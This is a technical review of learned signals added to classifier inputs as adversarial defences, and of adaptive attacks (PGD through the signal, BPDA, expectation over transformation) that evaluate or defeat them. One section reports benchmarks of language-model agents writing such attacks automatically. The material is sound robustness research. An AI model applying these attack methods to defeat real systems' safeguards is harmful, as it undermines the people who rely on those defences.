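Even so, the blank border may be at a disadvantage. Each epoch ends with training on images with the signal, and the running averages in the network's batch normalisation layers mostly reflect recent batches. With common settings, each new batch contributes 10% to the average, and a pass over CIFAR-10 in batches of 256 has about 195 batches. By the end of step 4, the stored statistics therefore come almost entirely from images with the signal. Unless Lee and colleagues recomputed them, the blank-border test used these statistics to normalise images without the signal.

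The main gap is still the effect of the larger canvas, which could account for part of the gain. Lee and colleagues report no network trained throughout with a blank border or with a fixed, unoptimised random border. Their variant that picks one of ten learned signals at random is not a substitute, since all ten are optimised.

The experiment on signal width has the same weakness. With a border one pixel wide, accuracy under PGD was about the same as with no border. Accuracy rose as the border widened to 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and to 10 on Tiny-ImageNet. Lee and colleagues conclude that a wider signal has more capacity to defend. On CIFAR-10, widening the border from one pixel to five increases the number of learned values from 396 to 2,220, but it also enlarges the canvas from 1.1 to 1.7 times the area of the picture. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra learned values from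 that of the larger canvas.

### The input-gradient measurements

Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller input gradients, which they measured in two experiments. In the first, they took a trained network and fitted a separate signal to each image, using its true label. The Euclidean norm of the input gradient fell on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. This was almost bound to happen, because fitting the signal to the true label saturates the loss, which shrinks the gradient even if the decision boundary has not moved. The printed update for this experiment uses the gradient with respect to the image instead of the signal. This is presumably a slip, since the two gradients have different shapes.

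The second experiment used the universal signal, and the gradient norms fell again. This result is more relevant because a defender would have to use the universal signal, but the same objection applies. Even a blank border can also shrink the gradient.

Lee and colleagues also plotted the loss around randomly selected Tiny-ImageNet images, along one random direction and one adversarial direction. The loss surface is flatter with the signal, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. A saturated loss also looks flat, so the plot cannot rule out masking. They do not report the ratio of the margin to its gradient, a measure that saturation does not affect.

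### The gains in proportion

No other group appears to have published a replication of the booster signal or an attack on it. The repository of KAIST, the Korean university where Lee and colleagues did the work, lists two Web of Science citations of the paper. The paper links to code for most of the training methods it builds on, but not for the signal itself. The only outside check on the size of the gains is a comparison with networks that other people have tested.

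Some networks trained with the same methods do better without a signal than Lee and colleagues' networks do with one. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a FAT network with 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack and a TRADES network with 53.08%, neither trained on extra data. Lee and colleagues' versions reached 46.72% and 49.85% without the signal, and 47.75% and 52.80% with it. The leaderboard's networks have 34 layers rather than 28, and its TRADES network uses a very slightly smaller perturbation budget. For standard adversarial training, the leaderboard's network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy, which is lower than Lee and colleagues' version with the signal. Network size and the details of training can evidently matter more than the signal.

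The top-ranked networks perform far better. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents the network that ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Synthetic training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
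| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10, HAT with booster signal | none | 87.95% | 54.55% |

The two WideResNet-28-10 networks in the table have the same basic architecture, but the one trained on synthetic images is 13 points more robust than the best booster network and more accurate on clean images. Its training loss also differs, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole gap, but other evidence suggests that they matter a great deal. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of synthetic images in a vision transformer's training data. The network kept 56.85% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when 90% of the images were synthetic. Their largest transformer,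 trained for 10,000 epochs, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. This is higher than first place on the leaderboard, which does not list the model.

Bartoldson and colleagues worked out how best to divide computation between the network and its data. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results with the formula

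loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. At the computing budget of the previous leader, the formula recommended a much smaller network and more data, and the resulting WideResNet-82-8 did better with less than a third of the weights. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

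The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, plausibly because some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 examine the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the best network. These reviewers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, because the attack had turned them into pictures of something else or of nothing recognisable.

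The gains reported for recent add-ons to adversarially trained networks are about as large as the booster signal's. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against a set of attacks weaker than AutoAttack. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) put a new output layer on the leading network, which raised its robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.8 points. That test used a purpose-built set of attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

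Gains this small can disappear when someone adapts the attack to the defense. MeanSparse, an add-on that flattens small variations in a trained network's features, raised the leading network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and another's from 71.07% to 72.08%. The evaluators then replaced the gradient of the flattening step with a smooth approximation that an attack can use. RobustBench now lists the two defended networks at 73.10% and 68.94%, both below their accuracy without MeanSparse.

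The booster signal has no flattening step, and gradients pass easily through a border, so there is less reason to expect a collapse. Lee and colleagues intend the signal to work with any adversarial training method, but they did not try it on a network trained with synthetic images, so it is not known whether a border would still add two points to a network that starts at 67% or 73%.

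## Adaptive attacks on classifiers with an injected signal

A classifier with an injected signal is easier to attack than most defended classifiers. The composed function f(B(x, b)) usually has ordinary gradients, so an attacker who knows b can run PGD on it with little extra code. However, published tests often don't attack this composed function. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one using only known techniques. The inventors of nearly all these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but in many cases they had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

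### Putting the signal inside the attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence whenever gradients can flow through it. For an injected signal, write z = B(x + δ, b) for what the classifier receives. The chain rule then gives the gradient the attacker needs:

∇_δ L(f(B(x + δ, b)), y) = Jᵀ ∇_z L(f(z), y),

where J holds the derivatives of z with respect to δ. With a border, multiplying by Jᵀ just crops the gradient to the area of the picture. If the defender shrinks the picture to make room, Jᵀ also spreads the gradient back over the original pixels. With prompt tokens, the gradient returns through the image tokens, and the prompt affects it through the attention layers. Standard software computes all of this automatically.

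Clipping in an overlay can make the gradient zero at a pixel even when the attacker can change the result. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.90 and the overlay adds 0.12. The injection operator clips the sum, 1.02, to 1, and the gradient there is zero because a tiny change to the pixel leaves the result at 1. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the pixel by 0.031, which brings the result down to 0.989. A gradient attack that starts at the clean pixel gets no information about this change from the gradient there.

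Athalye and colleagues solve such problems with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence unchanged but, when computing the gradient, replaces the derivative of the problematic step with that of a similar smooth function. The identity function is often good enough for steps that roughly preserve their input, such as clipping or JPEG compression. Using BPDA and averaging over random steps, they reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest input transformation from over 60% to 0%. The attack became far weaker or failed completely when they also used the smooth function in place of the real step to compute the outputs.

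Some defences choose among several signals. Gradients can flow through the choice if it is made by comparing scores, as in C-AVP. When a first classification picks the signal instead, the choice changes abruptly and has no useful gradient. The attacker can then run a separate attack for each signal, adding a loss term that pushes the first classification towards picking that signal, and keep any result that fools the real classifier.

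The attack's loss also has to suit the defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data so confident that rounding errors set their gradients to zero. A modified AutoAttack margin loss restored the gradients. A signal trained with cross-entropy can cause the same problem by making the classifier more confident.

The attacker should then check that the attack has converged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests doubling the number of steps to see whether accuracy falls further. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks that move each pixel by one level per step generally converge in fewer than 1,000 steps. The paper also recommends at least one attack that uses only the classifier's scores and one that uses only its final label, because misleading gradients cannot affect either. These attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image, whereas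 AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000.

An attack that ignores the signal can still supply extra candidate adversarial examples. The attacker can compute them on the network without the signal, where gradients may be cleaner, and then try them on the full classifier, which adds the signal to its input.

### Averaging over random choices

If the defence draws a random signal or transformation r for each image, the gradient from one draw may not help against the next. The attacker should therefore average the gradient over n draws at every step, a method known as expectation over transformation:

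∇ₓ average of L(f_r(x), y) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y).

Averaging finished perturbations instead of gradients can move a pixel in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss has slopes of +5, −1 and −1 at one pixel under three draws. The average slope is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. Three separate attacks would change it by +ε, −ε and −ε, which average to −ε/3. This lowers the pixel and uses only a third of the budget.

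Athalye and colleagues tested the method on a defence that in effect adds a blank border of random width and position. The defence resizes a 299 × 299 picture to a random size below 331 × 331 and fills the rest of a 331 × 331 canvas with zeros. Its inventors argued that attacking over all 12,528 combinations of size and position would be computationally impossible. The strongest attack they tried used a small fixed set of combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues instead sampled new combinations throughout the attack and reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times it was tested.

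Mixup Inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, comes even closer to an injected signal. It blends the incoming picture x with other pictures s₁, …, s_K and averages the network's scores z over the blends:

(1/K) Σₖ z(0.6x + 0.4sₖ).

In the stronger version, K is 15 and the defence picks the other pictures at random from those whose predicted label differs from x's, so each is in effect a random overlay. The defence's inventors argued that it should work because blending shrinks the perturbation to 60% of its size, and because the large shift towards another picture should disrupt an attack that works only near x.

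The strongest network tested was adversarially trained and had 42.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without blending. With blending, accuracy was 63.4% against an attack not designed for the defence and about 57% against the inventors' own adaptive attack, which, according to their code, averaged finished perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed gradients through the whole blending step, with new random pictures at each of 50 PGD steps, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. Only 1.4 points of the apparent 21-point gain remained, and they expected more steps to remove some of that too. Blending may have helped so little because it shrinks the picture's contribution along with the perturbation.

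A weak attack can also make a defence less robust if the defender trains with it. ME-Net, another of the thirteen, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of its adversarially trained version from 50% to 32% by averaging the gradient over 40 random draws. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. They suggest that ME-Net did worse because the attack used in training ignored the randomness and was too weak to find the worst perturbations.

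### Signs that an attack has failed

An attacker who can do more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues derive several warning signs from this principle:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack;
- an attack that uses only queries or transferred examples succeeds more often than a gradient attack;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
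- a larger budget does not lower accuracy;
- accuracy stays above zero when the budget is unlimited.

The last test is easy to apply to a fixed signal. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture the same grey. The composed classifier then receives the same input each time and gives the same label, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any picture with one from another class, so accuracy should reach zero unless the classifier ignores the picture. If accuracy under PGD is still 30% at either budget, PGD is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

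Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off bits, failed the second test. An adversarially trained network using the encoding was 80% accurate against its inventors' white-box attack but 67% accurate against examples transferred from another network. BPDA then lowered accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

FGSM alone is a poor test because networks can also learn to mask their gradients. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that training on one-step attacks such as FGSM can reach a low loss by making the loss surface so curved that a single gradient step no longer approximates it well, which leaves the network open to many-step attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a related failure, in which an ImageNet network trained on FGSM examples had 76.6% accuracy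 on clean images but 88.7% under FGSM at a budget of eight levels. The attack uses the true label to compute the perturbation, and the network had apparently learned to read the label from the pattern.

When a defence passes these checks, the evidence for its robustness is stronger. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model did well against attacks using gradients computed through it, but failed against query attacks and BPDA, as one would expect from gradient masking. Another kept its accuracy against all these attacks, and ordinary PGD through the defence was the strongest or close to it. At a budget of 16/255, however, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradient even on the second model, so a defence can pass at one budget and show signs of masking at another.

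All comparisons between attacks assume that both target the same function, with the signal included.

### Automating the search

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed program can replace an attack designed for the defence in question. Language models can automate attacks in a different way, by reading the defence's code and writing an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models do this. Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as tidy teaching exercises, but 37% of those in real research code. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30% respectively.

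In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had each agent run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM and then extend the attack to PGD. Of 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13, and PGD cut accuracy to less than half its clean value on 11. When gradients were misleading, the agents never found the right fix.

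These scores are from early and mid-2025 and are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Even then, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Fixed borders and prompt tokens should be among the easier targets because they are already differentiable. At these prices, there is little excuse for publishing a signal without attacking the composed classifier.

### Prompt tokens that looked robust

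*ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of how much depends on including the signal. The paper adapts ViT-B, a vision transformer with 86 million weights and no adversarial training, to CIFAR-10 while keeping most of the weights frozen. In the simplest version, the defender learns a new output layer and tokens that enter at the first layer. In a larger version, the defender adds tokens to the keys and values of every attention layer and also retrains the patch embedding, which turns image patches into tokens.

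They first used two established training methods, standard adversarial training and TRADES, computing perturbations on the network without the prompt. The table compares the results when the test attack ignored the prompt and when it included it.

| Learned parts | Training | Clean | PGD without prompt | FGSM without prompt | PGD with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | Standard | 93.21% | 87.62% | 78.92% | 1.15% |
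| Tokens in every layer, patch embedding | Standard | 94.84% | 90.30% | 82.49% | 3.04% |
| Input tokens | TRADES | 89.79% | 84.87% | 79.65% | 1.01% |
| Tokens in every layer, patch embedding | TRADES | 92.64% | 89.65% | 85.93% | 3.17% |

All versions also have a retrained output layer, and the PGD attack takes ten steps. With input tokens and standard training, accuracy falls from 87.62% to 1.15% when the attacker includes the prompt, below the 10% expected from always guessing the same class.

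### Masked gradients or the wrong function?

Eskandar and colleagues attribute the false robustness to gradient masking, specifically to "shattered" gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradients that are missing or incorrect. Their main evidence is that FGSM succeeds more often than PGD in every row when neither attack includes the prompt. A simpler explanation is that these attacks targeted f(x) instead of f(B(x, b)). The gradient of f(x) can be correct and still be of little use against f(B(x, b)).

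The two explanations predict different results when the attacker includes the prompt.

| Test | If the composed classifier masks its gradients | If the first attack targeted the wrong function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD with the prompt | Leaves accuracy too high until someone repairs the gradients | Works without any repair | 1.01% to 3.17% accuracy |
| Query attack compared with PGD, both with the prompt | Query attack does better | PGD does at least as well | PGD does better |
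| FGSM compared with PGD, both with the prompt | FGSM may do better | PGD does better | Not reported |

The first result is hard to reconcile with masking, since ten steps of unmodified PGD were enough to break the defence. The second comes from RayS, an attack that uses only the classifier's final label. For the larger version with standard training, RayS left 5.06% accuracy and PGD with the prompt left 3.04%. With TRADES, the figures were 11.71% and 3.17%. PGD with the prompt was stronger in both cases, so the composed classifier's gradients were evidently useful. Eskandar and colleagues count the success of RayS as a further sign of masking, but they compare it with PGD without the prompt.

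FGSM's advantage over PGD in the first tests could also arise without masking, because one-step examples often transfer better between networks. Kurakin and colleagues tested this on two copies of an ImageNet network trained from different random starting weights, with a budget of 16 levels. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for an iterative version of FGSM. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) also found that FGSM examples transfer better than those from four or more steps. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) attributes the difference to many-step attacks overfitting to the network they are computed on.

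Better transfer may not explain the whole difference. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all images, including those that had not fooled the first copy, the second copy's error rates were 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterative attack. That gap is one point, while FGSM leads by 3.7 to 8.7 points in the prompt experiments. The rest may come from training, because the prompts were trained on perturbations computed without the prompt, presumably by a many-step attack. The PGD test therefore resembled their training data more closely than the FGSM test did.

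Results from AdaEA, an attack that transfers adversarial examples from several ordinary networks, fit this account. Transferred examples usually work well against models with masked gradients, because the attacker never uses the target's gradients. But with standard training, accuracy was 66.55% under AdaEA, compared with 5.06% under RayS. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the prompts had learned to handle perturbations from naturally trained networks.

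The wrong-function explanation is therefore the better one, although running FGSM with the prompt would have tested it more directly. The disagreement does not affect their remedy, which is to include the prompt whenever they compute a perturbation, but it matters for anyone interpreting a similar result. An attacker facing masked gradients needs BPDA, a new loss or a query attack, whereas one who attacked the wrong function only has to rerun the attack on the right one.

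### Training against attacks that include the prompt

Eskandar and colleagues' own method, ADAPT, computes the training perturbations on the composed classifier. It minimises

L(f(B(x, b)), y) + λ · L_adv,

where L_adv is either the cross-entropy on the attacked image or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predictions for the attacked and clean images differ. The table compares ADAPT with earlier training methods, which use the same learned parts, and with adversarial training of the whole network. NFGSM is a one-step form of adversarial training that starts from strong random noise. All attacks include the prompt where there is one.

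| Method | Learned values | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 820,000 | 94.84% | 3.04% | 0.67% | 1.70% |
| TRADES | 820,000 | 92.64% | 3.17% | 1.85% | 4.20% |
| MART | 820,000 | 52.28% | 12.10% | 9.62% | 15.25% |
| NFGSM | 820,000 | 77.95% | 0.10% | 0.60% | 2.03% |
| ADAPT, cross-entropy | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% | 35.94% | 19.90% |
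| ADAPT, KL divergence | 820,000 | 68.43% | 40.21% | 35.90% | 18.05% |
| Standard, whole network | 86 million | 82.42% | 53.41% | 46.67% | 34.77% |
| TRADES, whole network | 86 million | 84.02% | 54.19% | 47.45% | 36.48% |

Including the prompt during training clearly helps. But the paper's headline accuracy of about 40% comes from testing against ten-step PGD, and AutoAttack cuts it by half. The cross-entropy version has 19.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, a little over half of what standard adversarial training of the whole network achieves.

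Under RayS, ADAPT kept 43.05% accuracy in the cross-entropy version and 40.09% in the KL version. The first is above the PGD figure and the second is almost equal to it, so the RayS results show no clear sign of masking. AutoAttack reduced accuracy much further, which shows that ten-step PGD and RayS both missed many adversarial examples.

The AutoAttack column is puzzling, because accuracy under AutoAttack should be the lowest in every row. For the four earlier methods with prompts, it is higher than under the Carlini-Wagner loss, by 5.6 points for MART. For ADAPT and the fully trained networks, it is 11 to 18 points lower, an unusually large gap. A larger perturbation budget for AutoAttack could explain the large gap but not the higher accuracies, which testing AutoAttack on fewer images could partly explain. The paper's text gives no numerical budget, so readers cannot safely compare these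 figures with results at 8/255.

On other data sets, ADAPT's lead over earlier methods depends on the attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the cross-entropy version of ADAPT has 31.34% accuracy under PGD and 13.81% under AutoAttack. MART has 17.35% and 19.36%, but an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss lowers its accuracy to 14.03%. Judged by their lowest accuracy, the two methods are about equally robust, although ADAPT is more accurate on clean images (59.95% against 44.20%). On CIFAR-100, ADAPT's lowest accuracy is 7.92% and MART's is 4.99%. Full training with TRADES reaches 16.33% on Imagenette and 9.99% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

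Network size made little difference to ADAPT on CIFAR-10. Under PGD, the cross-entropy version had 34.33% accuracy with a smaller transformer and 39.49% with a larger one. ADAPT saves storage because each new task needs 820,000 values instead of 86 million. It does not save training time, since it took 18 hours for 20 epochs, while standard adversarial training of the whole network took 11 hours for 40.

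### How much the tokens contribute

About 590,000 of the 820,000 values that ADAPT learns are in the patch embedding, not in an injected signal, and retraining the patch embedding changes how the network processes every image. Eskandar and colleagues measured several combinations with the cross-entropy version.

| Learned parts, besides the output layer | Learned values | Clean | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
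| Input tokens | 19,000 | 44.72% | 15.24% |
| Tokens in every layer | 230,000 | 67.45% | 26.75% |
| Input tokens, patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80% | 29.44% |
| Tokens in every layer, patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05% | 38.27% |

Input tokens alone, the closest match to a fixed signal added to the input, reach only 15.24% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. AutoAttack would probably lower this further. The comparison does not show how much robustness the tokens add to a retrained patch embedding, because there is no run with the patch embedding and output layer but without tokens.

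Adding tokens in every layer worked better than adding them only at the input, but it also meant learning more values. To separate the effect of placement from the effect of the number of learned values, Eskandar and colleagues kept the total at 96 tokens and spread them over more of the network's 12 layers. The last column gives robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

| Tokens per layer × layers | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Robust ÷ clean |
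|---|---|---|---|
| 96 × 1 | 27.33% | 18.34% | 67% |
| 48 × 2 | 32.74% | 21.07% | 64% |
| 24 × 4 | 40.03% | 24.83% | 62% |
| 16 × 6 | 40.78% | 25.49% | 63% |
| 12 × 8 | 41.14% | 25.68% | 62% |
| 8 × 12 | 40.24% | 25.17% | 63% |

Robust accuracy rises by 6.5 points as the tokens are spread from one layer to four, then hardly changes. Eskandar and colleagues conclude that tokens in later layers change how the frozen network extracts features, while input tokens only give the same vulnerable network a different input. This agrees with Petrov and colleagues' result that a prompt has limited influence within a single layer. However, clean accuracy rises by 13 points over the same range, and the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under attack falls slightly. The gain in robust accuracy therefore comes from classifying more clean pictures correctly.

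## Secret and randomly chosen signals

Some defences rely on the attacker not knowing the signal, because the defender either keeps it secret or draws one at random for each image. A small secret can be legitimate if the defender can replace it efficiently after a leak and an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* sets these two conditions, following Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system must stay secure when everything except a key is public.

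One example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a network's output, much as an injected signal is added to the input. An attacker who knows what the output should have been can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector. A signal added to the input is harder to recover because it passes through the whole network, but it also affects every answer the attacker sees.

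### Robustness Tokens

Many developers build classifiers on a public network, so an attacker can download the same network, compute adversarial examples on it, and send them to the finished classifier. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) defends against this attack by adding ten secret prompt tokens to the input, leaving the public weights unchanged. The main tests use DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that turn a picture into general-purpose features, on which the developer trains a small output layer.

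Let r be the tokens, f(x) the features without them, and x′ an attacked version of x. Training maximises

average of cos( f([r, x]), f(x) ) + average of cos( f([r, x′]), f(x) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of attacked images back towards the clean ones. Neither term needs labels, so the same tokens can serve several tasks.

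To make the adversarial image x′, Pulfer and colleagues run 30 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) that push the features away from the direction they have for the clean image. The attack targets the original network, without the tokens.

Training levels off in just under 200 steps of eight images each. Each step takes 30 gradient computations for the attack and one for the tokens, so 200 steps take 6,200. A single token helps a great deal, and using more than ten brings little or no further gain. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for the networks without register tokens, which are extra tokens that some versions of DINOv2 already contain.

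| Network | Clean, without → with tokens | PGD, without → with tokens | AutoAttack, without → with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 80.0% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 31.9% | 0.5% → 29.5% |
| DINOv2-B | 83.4% → 83.1% | 0.0% → 50.0% | 0.9% → 46.4% |
| DINOv2-L | 85.5% → 84.2% | 0.3% → 62.9% | 1.8% → 60.1% |
| DINOv2-G | 85.2% → 85.6% | 0.3% → 63.1% | – |

Across all eight networks, with and without register tokens, clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. The tokens helped less with segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. DINOv2-L's segmentation score under attack rose from 4.5 to 21.2, compared with about 45 on clean images.

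Pulfer and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker knows the architecture, weights and training data. But the attacker ignores the tokens, so the attacks are signal-unaware. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says there is no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence, and calls resistance to them a bare minimum.

The attacks are also milder than the usual attacks of the same names. The PGD attack is limited to the usual 8/255 per pixel, but Pulfer and colleagues also require a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 40 decibels. This caps the root-mean-square change at 1% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels, while an attack that used the full 8/255 at every pixel would change each by 8 levels.

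AutoAttack normally runs its four attacks in order and stops attacking an image once one succeeds. Almost every image can be successfully attacked on the undefended network, so the first attack probably produced nearly all the adversarial examples. The 60.1% for DINOv2-L therefore probably reflects mostly one transferred gradient attack rather than four different attacks.

Pulfer and colleagues report no attack that uses the tokens or an approximation of them, and nobody else seems to have published one. The closest evidence is from the first prompt tokens of Eskandar and colleagues, which were also trained on perturbations computed without the prompt. They lost nearly all their accuracy once the attacker included the prompt. Robustness Tokens will likely suffer a similar loss of accuracy, because their training objective does not prepare the network for perturbations aimed at the tokens.

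An attacker who lacks the tokens could train their own. Pulfer and colleagues concede this, but reply that the attacker would have to guess how many tokens the defender uses, in which layers and with which settings. Guessing takes little computation, however, because training a set of tokens requires 6,200 gradient computations, about as many as attacking the 1,600 training images once. The attacker could train a dozen sets with different settings and average the gradient over them.

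Pulfer and colleagues also suggest why the tokens work. Large transformers contain a few "massive activations", internal values far bigger than the rest. In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the attack shrank these values, and in DINOv2 the tokens restored them. In a third network, DeiT-III, the attack raised them instead. The measurements use one picture and its attacked version, so they only suggest a mechanism. If this explanation is right, the tokens repair one kind of damage, and an attacker who knew this could try to cause a different kind.

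### Attacking a defence known only in outline

Experiments are needed to show how closely an attacker has to guess the defence. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) studied an attacker who knows that the defender alters the input, but not how. They tested three deterministic forms of compression and three kinds of random noise on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with 93.56% clean accuracy. Against attacks that ignored the defence, five of the six alterations restored accuracy from zero to about 85% at their best strength. The partly informed attacker instead assumed strong Laplace noise, which is random noise with occasional large values, and adapted to it in a single step.

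| Actual defence | No attack | Attack assumes Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency compression | 93.32% | 3.05% |
| Fewer colour levels | 93.01% | 23.35% |
| SVD compression | 93.12% | 24.60% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.53% | 23.80% |
| Uniform noise | 91.60% | 39.15% |
| Laplace noise | 91.35% | 46.70% |

Guessing that the defence used Laplace noise worked better against the other five defences, where the guess was wrong, than against Laplace noise itself. With unlimited adaptive steps, Dziedzic and Krishnan reduced accuracy to zero.

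They attribute this to the size of the alteration, which mattered more than its type. A minimal perturbation is easy to undo, but an adversarial example pushed further past the decision boundary still fools the classifier after many different alterations, including some the attacker has never seen.

These defences blur the image or add noise, while a learned signal pushes the network in a chosen direction, so the result does not directly apply to learned signals. But it shows that an attacker can defeat a defence without identifying it, if the perturbation works against a range of possible defences. The attacker who trains a dozen sets of tokens would be using the same strategy.

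### Trigger activation

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, train the network itself to depend on the signal. The signal is an overlay τ, which they call a trigger, and the defender adds it to every image. The network learns to answer correctly when the trigger is present and to guess when it is absent. For C classes, the training loss is

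L(f(x + τ), y) + KL( f(x), uniform ),

where L is the cross-entropy and the second term measures how far the prediction for the plain image is from giving every class a probability of 1/C. Training uses no attacked images, so it takes 0.86 hours for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.6 hours for adversarial training.

In the simpler version, each value of the trigger is randomly set to +ε_t or −ε_t and then stays fixed. In the other version, training adjusts the trigger and the weights together, with no fixed limit on the trigger's size.

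The explanation for the robustness starts from the gap between the loss with the trigger, which is close to zero, and the loss without it, which is about 2.3 (ln 10, the cross-entropy of guessing among ten classes). Going from x + τ back to x therefore raises the loss steeply for every image, and Yu and colleagues call −τ a "fast path" for the attacker. There is no reason to expect a perturbation computed on another network to point along this path, so it should do less harm.

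The paper uses this to show that if the loss is linear between x and x + τ, a perturbation of size ε raises the average loss by at most (ε/ε_t)·ln C, and the worst perturbation points along −τ. With ε = 8/255 and ε_t = 64/255, the increase is at most 0.29.

Besides assuming linearity, the proof of the bound has another gap. It multiplies the average input gradient by a single δ, as if every image received the same perturbation. Real attacks compute a separate δ for each image and exploit gradients that cancel in the average. The bound also does not depend on where δ came from, so if it held for image-specific perturbations, it would limit white-box attacks as much as transferred ones. Yu and colleagues do not claim this.

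Adding a trigger nonetheless greatly improves accuracy under transferred attacks. On PGD examples generated from ordinary networks, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 11.29% without a defence, 15.38% with a fixed trigger of 1/255, 69.62% at 8/255 and 75.29% at 16/255. Larger fixed triggers brought no clear further gain. The learned trigger reached 85.49% on these examples and 91.93% on clean images, compared with 82.19% and 83.31% for adversarial training.

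Yu and colleagues then let the attacker train a substitute network using the defender's method. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy averaged over the four attacks used in both tests.

| Defence | Examples from ordinary networks | Examples from networks trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.3% |
| Fixed random trigger, 16/255 | 72.2% | 65.1% |
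| Learned trigger | 83.4% | 62.0% |

The two figures in the first row should be identical but differ by about three points, so differences of that size mean little. The learned trigger's fall of 21 points is much larger, and takes it from slightly ahead of adversarial training to five points behind.

The fixed trigger loses only seven points, perhaps because the attacker's random trigger has nothing in common with the defender's. With a learned trigger, the attacker can repeat the defender's optimisation and may get a similar result. Yu and colleagues do not report how similar the triggers were, so this is a guess, but if it is right, learning the signal makes it harder to keep secret.

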